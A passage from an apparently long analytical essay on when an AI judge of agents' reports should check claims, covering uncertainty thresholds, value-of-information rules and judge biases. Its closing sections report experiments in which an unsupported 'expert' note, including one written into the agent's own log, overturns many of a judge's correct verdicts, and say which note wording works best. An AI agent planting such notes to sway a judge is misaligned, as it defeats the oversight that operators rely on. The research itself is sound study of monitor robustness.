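Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict need and utility before any tool call, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The need classifier ranked cases reliably better than chance in 15 of the 18 combinations of the three search tasks and six open models. The utility classifier did so in 10, or in 12 when it also received a description of the tool. The average AUROC was about 0.68 for need, 0.63 for utility, and 0.61 for utility with the description.

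Utility was therefore harder to predict, though not impossible. The proposed explanation is that need depends only on the model and the task, and the model's internal states partly reflect what it knows, whereas utility also depends on what the search engine will return and how well the model will use it. A description of the search tool does not reveal that a search for "Sky Blue" will bring up football clubs. An AI judge faces the same difficulty, because its hidden states may show that it lacks a fact, but not whether the company's records contain it.

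The need classifier was still useful for allocating a limited number of searches. With searches allowed on 40% of the entities, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.74 when it chose which entities to search for and 0.78 when the classifier chose. The model's own choices were a weak baseline, however, because it tried to search for 95% of the entities and the program granted its first requests until the budget ran out. Searching for a random 40% would also have scored 0.68 + 0.4 × (0.82 − 0.68) = 0.74.

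### Beating a random choice

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) use random choice as the baseline in *Know Before You Fetch*. They point out that studies usually compare selective retrieval with a system that always reads five or more passages, which makes it easy to show that selective retrieval reads fewer. A system can also read fewer passages without examining the questions, by reading one passage every time or one for a random half of the questions. Selective retrieval is worth having only if it does better than these simple methods.

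Dong and colleagues had a model answer questions with zero, one or five passages. Their selective policies used the length-normalised log-probability of the model's answer without passages to decide how many to supply. They compared each selective policy with the best *simple policy* under the same cap on the average number of passages per question. A simple policy always supplies the same number of passages, or picks at random between two fixed numbers. They chose the simple policy and the selective policies' thresholds on one part of the data, and scored both kinds of policy on another.

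The passages came from two sources. In the *pool* settings, each question came with its own small set of candidates, which usually contained the answer. In the Wikipedia settings, the search covered 3.5 million passages and was much less successful. The *rescue rate* is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong without passages and right with five. The *harm rate* is the share that it gets right without passages and wrong with five. Gains are percentage points of accuracy above the best simple policy, for caps of half a passage and two passages per question.

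| Questions, Qwen3 model and source | Right with none | Right with five | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Gain, cap 0.5 | Gain, cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 14.7% | 30.8% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
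| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 1.2 | 3.5 |

With an average of half a passage per question, using the model's confidence to choose which questions got a passage helped in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. In the first row, giving one passage to a random half of the questions would yield about 66% accuracy, and giving it to the half where the model was least confident about 73%. A judge with far fewer checks than claims is in the same situation, and these results are the comparison's best evidence for the uncertainty rule.

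With a cap of one passage or more, the selective policy's advantage nearly vanished in the pool settings. It fell behind when the simple policy could also read two or three passages, trailing by 1.3 points on TriviaQA with a cap of two. On Wikipedia, the smaller model's 5.1-point gain on TriviaQA held up under other ways of scoring answers, but the larger model's 3.5-point gain on Natural Questions shrank to 0.6 when only exact answers counted.

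The harm rate explains much of this pattern. Without a budget, a rule that always chose correctly between reading no passages and reading five would beat the better of the two fixed policies by the smaller of the rescue and harm rates. In the Natural Questions pool, always reading five passages spoils only 2.1% of the answers, so a perfect rule could add at most 2.1 points. For the smaller model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, it could add 13.2 points. The policy has to find the cases where a passage helps, and a passage may not help even when the model is uncertain about its answer.

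The same arithmetic applies to the thousand verdicts, 100 of which are wrong. As before, a check corrects 80% of the errors it examines, and 70 of the errors are among the 300 least confident verdicts. Here a check can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, with the same probability for every right verdict. The table shows how many errors remain.

| Right verdicts spoiled by a check | No checks | 300 at random | 300 least confident | All 1,000 |
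|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 76 | 44 | 20 |
| 2% | 100 | 81 | 49 | 38 |
| 10% | 100 | 103 | 67 | 110 |

An operator who is able to check everything should do so if checks never do harm. But if checks turn one right verdict in ten wrong, checking everything is worse than checking nothing, and the uncertainty rule helps because it leaves most of the right verdicts unchecked. If the 300 least confident verdicts were mostly about claims like C, though, the judge would correct almost nothing by checking them, and random checks would do better.

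### How much to read, and what the first answer costs

Confidence was a much better guide to whether to read at all than to how much to read. Dong and colleagues took the questions on which extra reading changed the result, and measured how well low confidence separated answers that the reading corrected from answers that it spoiled. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 for going from no passage to one, but between 0.44 and 0.58, close to guessing, for going from one passage to five. In two of the pool settings, the search engine's similarity scores did better on this second decision, at 0.69 and 0.61, but they exist only after a search. A judge's initial doubt may therefore be a reason to begin checking, but it gives little indication of when to stop.

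Computing the confidence also takes time, because the model has to answer every question once without passages. For the smaller model on the TriviaQA pool, this took 107 milliseconds on average, while searching and answering with one passage took 146. The program spends the 107 milliseconds even when it then searches, so to be faster than always reading one passage, it would have to skip the search for more than 107/146 = 73% of the questions.

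When Dong and colleagues allowed the simple policy the same total time, the gains in the pool settings became losses, including one of 6.1 points on TriviaQA at the half-passage cap. Gains of 1.0 to 4.4 points remained in three of the four Wikipedia settings, where the policy skipped most searches. They timed questions one at a time, and processing many together could make the first answer take relatively less time.

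For claim D, the first verdict takes very little time compared with restoring a backup. But counting rows may take a database only a few milliseconds, and for a check that fast, asking the judge how sure it is takes longer than running the query.

### Claims that are cheap to check at any confidence

Some kinds of claim, such as citations, nearly always meet the first three conditions. A citation has a title, authors, a venue and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that a public service can look up. In *HALLMARK*, the test of citation checkers, most models were worst at detecting entries with another paper's authors or with one or two words of the title changed. Such an entry looks as plausible as a correct one, so a judge that only reads it has little reason to doubt it.

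Checking only whether the DOI exists caught 21.8% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the valid ones. This check cannot catch a real DOI attached to the wrong title, and more than half of the valid entries had no DOI to check.

Giving a model more tools raised detection, but false alarms remained high or increased. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of valid entries without tools and 48% with up to five searches of bibliographic databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% when it could call a rule-based checker, more than three times its rate without tools. The models tended to treat one missing record as proof of fabrication, although each database leaves out many real papers. This fails the fourth condition, because the database correctly returned no record and the model drew the wrong conclusion from that.

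Reversing the order worked much better. The program first ran the rule-based checker on every entry, then sent only the entries the checker could not settle to a model with search tools. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 citations, 20 of them faulty. The study treats this 2% share as realistic for submitted papers.

| Method | Faulty citations caught, of 20 | Valid citations flagged, of 980 |
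|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1, optional database searches | 19 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 18 | 158 |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the same team developed the checker alongside the benchmark. Even so, it shows a workable alternative to the uncertainty rule, in which the tool checks every citation, regardless of the model's confidence, and a model handles only the cases the tool leaves unresolved.

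A check can also settle claims about the state of a computer after an agent has finished a task. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, including browsers, office software and file managers. For each program, an AI agent wrote code that inspects the program's real state, for instance by reading a saved document or querying a browser's history database. Each task averages about seven such checks, and the score of the agent being tested is the share that pass. An AI judge working from screenshots can accept a result that looks right on screen when the underlying state is wrong. The coded checks agreed with human reviewers more closely than an AI judge did, especially where success depended on details of the program's state.

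The code can also be wrong, for example if it assumes the wrong structure for a program's database. To find such errors, Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt about 15 easy or moderate tasks in each program. An AI evaluator examined each result independently. Where its verdict differed from the code's, the system determined which was wrong and repaired the code if necessary. The AI judge was therefore useful for testing the checks, even though it was less accurate than they were. However, the benchmark favours coded checks because it kept only tasks whose outcome a program could inspect. Ordinary agent reports contain more claims like C.

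Claim A closely resembles these tasks. An operator who knows that agents often migrate databases could write one query that compares the customer numbers in the two tables, and run it after every migration. The query would find the 22 missing customers whether the judge's doubt was 2% or 40%. Restoring the backup for claim D costs twenty times as much, so whether to do it every time depends on how much a broken backup would cost the company.

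## How the cost of being wrong changes the decision

Premise 3 of the argument for the uncertainty rule is that all false claims do about the same harm when accepted. Most of the experiments described so far build in this assumption by scoring every wrong answer the same, but in the migration report the losses range from $1 to $5,000.

### The invariance argument

An uncertainty score depends only on the claim and the model, but the decision to check a claim should also depend on how much harm an error would do. As the potential harm grows, the score stays the same, but at some point the right decision changes from accepting the claim to checking it. So no rule that uses only the score, such as a fixed threshold, can be right at every level of harm, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

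Suppose the agent first rehearses the migration on dummy data and reports that it copied all 4,812 rows. The judge reads the same sentence as in the real report and again puts the chance of error at 2%. Missing rows in a rehearsal cost about 50 cents, because someone has to run the script again. The expected loss is one cent, so it isn't worth paying a dollar to count the rows. On the live database the expected loss is $10, so the count is worth the dollar.

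Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TARG, make this argument in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* about AI agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. It can send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the memory is the same in both cases.

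They call a memory *critical* to an action if an error in it would change what the action costs. The cost of an error therefore depends on how someone uses the claim. An error in claim B's creation date costs $1 if the date only appears in a document. If the company used the date to decide which customer records to delete, the same error could cost more than an error in any other claim in the report.

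The score is still useful because the decision depends partly on the probability of error. A threshold would also do little harm if errors in all claims were about equally serious, or if the claims with the most serious potential errors happened to get the highest scores. In the migration report, however, the two most uncertain claims are the ones where an error would be least serious.

### When a check is worth its price

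Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the loss from accepting it if it is, d the chance that a check detects the error, and c the cost of the check. If the judge accepts the claim unchecked, its expected loss is pL. A check reduces that to p(1 − d)L. The saving is pLd, so the judge should check when

p × L × d > c

The saving is the *value of information*, a decision-theory measure of how much a piece of evidence improves the expected result of a decision. Wang and colleagues credit it to Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dividing both sides of the rule by L × d gives a threshold on the probability of error, c/(Ld), that differs by claim. The table applies the rule to the migration report, assuming every check is perfect (d = 1).

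| Claim | Probability of error | Loss if accepted and false | Expected loss | Cost of a check | Check when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Row count | 2% | $500 | $10 | $1 | 0.2% |
| B. Creation date | 40% | $1 | $0.40 | $1 | never |
| C. Easier to maintain | 50% | $3 | $1.50 | no check exists | never |
| D. Backup | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | $20 | 0.4% |

The judge checks A and D and skips B, the reverse of the 20% threshold's choices. If the judge could spend only $20, it would restore the backup, which saves $12.50 for each dollar spent on checking, compared with $10 for the row count and 40 cents for the date.

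For claim C, the judge can only accept, reject or abstain. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the threshold for choosing between two actions when the two possible mistakes have different costs. For a judge, it says to reject when the probability of error exceeds

cost of rejecting a true claim / (cost of rejecting a true claim + cost of accepting a false one)

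If rejecting C when it is true would cost $1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, and the judge's 50% doubt is enough to reject it. So even when no check is available, whether a given level of doubt justifies rejecting a claim depends on the stakes.

The rule tolerates large errors in the probabilities. The judge's 2% for claim A could be nearly ten times too high and the count would still be worth a dollar. An estimate that is far too low is more dangerous. If the judge put the chance of error at 0.1%, the expected loss would be 50 cents and it would skip the count, so it can still miss an error when it is overconfident. One remedy is to set a minimum probability, as in the system Wang and colleagues built, which keeps probabilities between 1% and 99%. With that floor, the expected loss on claim A is at least $5, so the judge always counts the rows.

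### Accept, check or abstain

Checks sometimes give the wrong result, and a judge can abstain and pass a claim to a person. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with an imperfect check should go ahead when little is at stake, check when more is at stake, and decline without checking when the stakes are very high. If checking takes too many resources, there may be no level of stakes at which the agent should check.

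The result also applies to a judge. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false. A check costs $0.50 and is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Abstaining costs $5 for a person's time.

The check will confirm the claim 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). When it does, the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to 0.6%. In the other 14% of cases the check contradicts the claim, and the chance that it is false rises to 68%. The expected costs are then:

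- **Accept:** 0.1 × L.
- **Abstain:** $5.
- **Check, then accept if the result confirms the claim and abstain if it does not:** 0.50 + 0.14 × 5 + 0.005 × L, or 1.20 + 0.005 × L. The last term covers the 0.5% of cases in which the claim is false and the check wrongly confirms it.

| Loss if accepted and false | Accept | Check | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $5 | accept |
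| $20 | $2.00 | $1.30 | $5 | check |
| $500 | $50.00 | $3.70 | $5 | check |
| $1,000 | $100.00 | $6.20 | $5 | abstain |

Accepting the claim is cheapest when L is below about $12.60, checking is cheapest between there and $760, and abstaining is cheapest above $760. Under the simpler rule, pLd > c, the judge would start checking at about $5.30. That threshold is too low because the rule ignores the $5 that the judge pays whenever the check contradicts the claim, including the 4.5% of cases in which the claim is true and the check is wrong.

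The judge should stop checking once the stakes are high enough, because a 0.6% chance of error remains even after the check confirms a claim. With $1,000 at stake, that chance of error means an expected loss of $5.81, which is more than the cost of asking a person. A perfect check would leave no chance of error, so the judge would check every claim with more than $10 at stake, however high the stakes, at an expected cost of $1 each. If the perfect check cost more than $4.50, however, the judge would do better to send high-stakes claims straight to a person.

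### Why some checks are worthless

If only $5 is at stake, the judge should accept the claim whatever the check shows. Even after a contradicting result, accepting costs 68% of $5 on average, or $3.39, while abstaining costs $5. The average expected loss after the check is 0.86 × $0.03 + 0.14 × $3.39 = $0.50, the same as before it. Wang and colleagues show that whenever the action is fixed, evidence raises the expected loss in some cases and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel out. A check has value only if some possible result would change the decision.

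With more than $860 at stake, a single check is again not worth running, because the judge would abstain even if the check confirmed the claim. Running two checks can still be worthwhile. Suppose $1,000 is at stake and a second check has the same cost and accuracy as the first but makes its mistakes independently. The judge accepts the claim only if both checks confirm it. The expected cost is $0.93 for checks, $0.94 for abstentions and $0.25 for false claims that pass both checks. The total is $2.12, compared with $5 for abstaining without checking. Repeating the same row count would not help, since a flaw in the query would produce the same error twice.

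A judge that values each check separately misses such pairs. When Wang and colleagues let their system look two checks ahead, it allowed 100% of the safe actions in their development cases, up from 17%, and the average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

Language models often run tests that aren't worth the cost, even when they know the cost. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models collaboration problems that stated every probability and cost, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. In 74 of the problems, the model could test one of two partners, at a cost, before deciding whether to replace one of them. The test wasn't worth its cost in 32 of these. Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs at all.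 Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth their cost.

### Two tests on simulated agents

Wang and colleagues turned the analysis into a program called AMV-Guard, which intercepts an agent's action before it takes effect. It lists the remembered facts that the action relies on and uses features such as each fact's age and source to estimate the chance that it is wrong. It then runs the check with the highest net value, updates its estimates and decides again.

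They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulation in which an agent sends messages and changes device settings. In most cases, they changed the simulated world after the agent had stored its memories, without telling the agent. The table gives results for 640 test cases, each run three times.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which the agent acted | Tasks completed |
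|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Run every usable check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Value of information, checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

The safety came with a large loss of *coverage*, the share of cases in which the agent acted. AMV-Guard's coverage was 44.2%, but the loss is less severe than it looks because two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful and it allowed all the safe ones. In another 31.8% of cases, the agent finished without acting after seeing the check's result. But the experimenters chose how often memories would be wrong, and a judge whose agents rarely make mistakes would face a different balance. Including mistakes in the agent's own planning, 7% of runs still ended in harm.

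A second experiment on 500 cases varied the size of the loss while keeping the evidence and the action the same. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. A version that ignored losses checked 15.8% at every level, and in the high-loss cases it let through harmful actions 64.2% of the time, while AMV-Guard never did. A policy based only on uncertainty checked every case, but it completed only 61% of the low-loss cases safely and still let through harm in 28% of the high-loss cases. AMV-Guard did no better than the version that ignored losses at the medium level, so in this test it prevented more harm than that version only in the high-loss cases.

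The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where the experimenters ran 100 tasks with accurate memories and again with outdated ones. AMV-Guard reduced harmful actions from 18.9% to 7.9%, but it blocked about 30% of the safe ones, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks instead of 35.5%. Checking cost 21% less than in a version that chose its checks in advance, which completed slightly more tasks. With so few tasks, small differences could be due to chance.

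### Value of information against a confidence threshold

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026; not the Dong of *Know Before You Fetch*) directly compares the two rules for agents that can ask a user questions before acting. At each turn, the agent writes a few possible questions, simulates the answers, and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the best one if the improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. The other method asks questions until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold.

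The test that varied the stakes was a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. Identifying an animal among 100 earned 1 point, and diagnosing a patient from 15 conditions earned 10. In one pair of games, each question took 0.05 points off the score, and the threshold method stopped once it was 90% confident. For the patient, it stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions and reached the right one, constipation. For the animal, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold method needed seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

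The averages are less one-sided. The GPT-4.1 figures add up scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, value of information scored 14.1 and the best threshold 11.5. Always asking up to twenty questions did slightly better than either, at 14.4. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the penalty per question increased. The other methods' settings were tuned separately for each penalty.

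| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 90% threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 90% threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | always five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | 50% threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | no questions |

The best competing method changed as the cost rose, as the formula c/(Ld) predicts, so a threshold tuned at one cost cannot simply be reused at another. At the highest cost, the value-of-information agent did worse than an agent that asked nothing. That should not happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals. Differences of about a point may not mean much, because another of their tables lists the Gemini agent's score in the first setting as 7.38 instead of 8.64.

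The researchers describe the method as free of tuning, but it relies on their own choice to value a diagnosis at ten animals.

### Who tells the judge what an error costs

A judge is rarely told how large the loss from an error would be. In ToolSandbox, Wang and colleagues sorted errors into categories such as a failed task, a message to the wrong recipient and a breach of policy, and estimated most of the loss weights from training cases in which the simulator showed the consequences. They acknowledge that without such a signal or an explicit policy, someone has to set the losses by hand. A mistake in setting them moves the boundary between accepting and declining without anyone noticing.

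A model could estimate the stakes from the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states for synthetic examples, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes ranked high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones more than 91% of the time, about as well as medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation.

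When set to wrongly flag 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 50 of 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch about 21, miss about 29, and raise 9 or 10 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter, set to flag more conversations.

The labels came from GPT-4o, and the datasets left out conversations it rated in the middle of the scale, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. McKenzie and colleagues call the concept of high stakes fuzzy and dependent on context. A question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit counted as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". A judge of agents' reports would have the same problem with a claim like "the company can restore the backup", which contains no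 alarming word. The probes also sort whole conversations into two classes, but a judge would need a separate estimate for each claim, ideally in dollars.

Even with the right numbers, a model may not use them well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models from several developers kept answering nearly every question as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, even when the best policy was to abstain on most of them. Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models on decisions such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Mentioning the costs also moved the stated probability by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence had not changed.

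Without reasoning, the small models correctly identified which cost, if any, the prompt left out in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. Five of the six models did best when one trained copy detected missing costs and another made the decision.

Larger and newer models seem to make better decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of Chu and Huang's 324 problems. But those problems stated every probability, and a judge has to estimate its own. When Chu and Huang supplied updated probabilities on 24 of the problems, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

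It is safer to ask the judge only for a probability, without mentioning the stakes in the prompt, and have ordinary code multiply that probability by a loss the operator has set. The operator would also have to estimate d, the chance that a check finds an error, which logs do not directly show. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that a single run shows the outcome with a tool call or without it, but never both. Measuring the difference a check makes would require running the same sample of cases with and without it, as Wu and colleagues did with compulsory search.

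### A separate threshold for each class of stakes

A defender of the uncertainty rule can accept all of this and propose several thresholds instead of one. An operator would sort claims into classes, such as trivial, ordinary and critical, and set a threshold for each. If L, c and d are constant within a class, a threshold of c/(Ld) makes the same decisions as the value-of-information rule.

The classes can be fairly broad. Suppose one class contains every claim with between $100 and $1,000 at stake, and a perfect check costs $1. The ideal threshold for checking is a 1% chance of error for a $100 claim and 0.1% for a $1,000 claim. A single threshold of about 0.3% is within a factor of 3.2 of the ideal for every claim in the class. The largest loss comes from skipping a $1,000 claim with an error probability just below the threshold, which costs about $2.20 more on average than checking it.

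There is some evidence from training for building the stakes into the threshold, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) and similar work do. In that paper's scoring rule, a requested threshold of 85% means that a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 85%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models hardly responded to penalties written in the prompt, and instead trained models with penalties built into the reward. Models each trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to whatever penalty it was given. An operator could also set separate limits for false acceptances and false rejections, as *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) does. That paper's method reserves its most resource-intensive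 check for the cases in which a lighter one is least certain.

Someone still has to assign each claim to a class, but that is easier than estimating how much harm an error would do. An operator could write the rules in advance, such as treating any claim about backups, deleted data or payments as critical. The judge's scores would also need recalibrating for each class, since Afrin and Shihab found that the reliability of such scores varies with the kind of task.

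When the threshold for checking is very low or very high, the judge's uncertainty has little effect on the decision. The threshold for counting the rows is 0.2%, but a judge's probabilities are unlikely to be accurate at that level, and if its estimated chance of being wrong has a floor of 1%, it would always count them. No level of doubt justifies checking the creation date. With a perfect $1 check and a 1% floor, uncertainty can change the decision only when being wrong would cost between $1 and $100. For a $20 check, the range is $20 to $2,000, and being wrong about the backup would cost well over $2,000.

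## What else moves a judge's confidence and verdict

Under Premise 4 of the argument for the uncertainty rule, the judge's confidence should depend on the evidence for a claim, not on how the report presents it, and the judge should follow the result of any check it makes. Experiments have found violations of both requirements, and a better uncertainty score cannot make a judge follow the result of a check.

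### Wording and tone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CTRLA*, built a search trigger that measures a model's confidence from its hidden states. They had GPT-4 write confident and unconfident statements on 27 topics, then ran the statements through a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model twice, telling it once to pretend to be a confident person and once to pretend to be an unconfident one. They used the main direction of the differences between the two sets of hidden states as their measure of confidence. As the model writes an answer, the program scores each word by how far its hidden state points along that direction, and it searches if any new, informative word scores too low.

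The signal separated 50 nursery-school questions from 50 unanswerable ones with 11 mistakes. But when Liu and colleagues gave the model passages about the same question that differed in how certain they sounded, the signal changed with the tone and phrasing. It also fell when the model wrote words such as "possible" and "may". This is unsurprising, because the direction comes from a contrast between two manners of speaking. They present this sensitivity as a strength and give examples, but don't measure how often it occurs. In a judge it would be a weakness, because one agent may write "I have confirmed that the backup restores" and another "the backup should restore" after doing the same work.

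Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a hedged source is often weaker evidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests a case where that reason doesn't apply, because the judge is given the correct answer and only has to say whether a model's answer to a trivia question matches it. GPT-4o reworded the answers to include phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but", and people checked that the results read naturally. The table shows how often two versions of Llama 3 accepted answers that GPT-4 had written.

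| Judge and answers | Plain wording | Confident wording | Doubtful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, right answers accepted | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| 8B, wrong answers accepted | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| 70B, right answers accepted | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| 70B, wrong answers accepted | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

A few words of doubt made the small judge reject about half of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted. The large judge changed much less, and among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the larger models were also less sensitive. Human judges ignored the expressions of doubt. Plainly stated answers were accepted most often, and confident wording did not help. An agent that honestly reports its doubts would therefore score worse with such a judge than one that leaves them out.

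### Labels and claimed authority

Information about a text's origin can also change a verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to pick the better of two answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels. When the labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual explanations. On creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. A preference for newer text might make sense for factual explanations, because knowledge advances, but it makes much less sense for creative writing.

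Four of the six judges never mentioned the date when they gave reasons for their factual verdicts. The judges also favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", and "expert" over "human". They mentioned these labels in at most about 2% of their reasons, so an operator reading the reasons would rarely learn that a label had affected the verdict.

Claimed authority has a much larger effect when it supports a specific wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added one note from a "verified source" to questions that models had answered correctly. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the correct answers, and more authoritative notes had more effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar pattern across four levels of claimed expertise, on scientific, legal and medical questions with fixed answers. Both studies tested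 models that answer questions, but a judge would see the same kind of note in a reviewer's comment or a label from an earlier screening.

Kumar and Chopra also found that deferring to a source and agreeing with the user are partly separate inside a model. In three families of open models, they removed a direction in the hidden states linked to sources, and deference to sources fell by 65 to 80 points. Removing the direction linked to users had far less effect on deference to sources. A developer who has trained a judge not to flatter users therefore can't assume it will also resist deferring to experts.

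Most of these studies count changed answers or verdicts, which understates the effect on whether a judge verifies a claim. Suppose a reassuring sentence lowers a judge's estimate that a claim is false from 25% to 15%. The judge accepts the claim in both cases, but if it verifies claims only when that estimate exceeds 20%, it no longer checks this one.

### A false note and a judge with tools

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges that can check for themselves resist such notes. They used four models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper calls its Opus model 4.7 in most places but 4.6 in the introduction and an appendix. The judges received the full log of an agent's work, along with tools for running code, querying databases, opening files or searching the web. The tasks came from five datasets and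 covered software repairs, terminal work, files, databases and web research.

Each case went through three steps:

1. The judge decided three times whether the agent had completed the task, and the majority verdict counted.
2. The judge did the same three more times with one added sentence that contradicted its first majority verdict. The sentence stated that a domain expert had reviewed the work and "determined with confidence" that the agent had left requirements unmet or, in the other direction, had met them all. It contained no evidence.
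3. The researchers compared both verdicts with the result of the dataset's own test of whether the task had succeeded.

The table pools the counts over the five datasets, giving about 980 cases per judge. The last two columns show each judge's accuracy if a note contradicts only its correct verdicts and if a note contradicts every verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy, no note | Note against correct verdicts | Note against every verdict |
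|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when notes contradicted its correct verdicts. The paper's headline figure, that a note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, matches the average for Opus when each dataset has equal weight. Across individual judges and datasets, the rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on databases (based on only 47 verdicts). Sonnet may look steadier than it is because it produced the software and terminal work itself and may have favoured its own output.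 Software repairs made up more than half of its cases.

The note was stronger than most remarks a judge would see in practice, so Brown and colleagues also tried a weak one, in which a reviewer admits to only skimming the work and thinks the agent "might not have fully completed the task". The weak note still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the strong one.

### Which notes worked best

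To find out which features of a note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible types of error. They measured the percentage of initially unmarked types that Sonnet marked after reading a note.

Notes with an assertion that the errors were present scored 46% to 65%, while notes with only a request that the judge look for them scored 22% to 24%. The score was 80% when the note named a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another AI judge, with nearly the same wording of the assertion. Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" lowered the score from 62% to 22%.

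The note's position also mattered. The same note scored 77% in the judge's instructions and 43% as a line in the agent's own log, which is usually the only one of the two the agent can write to.

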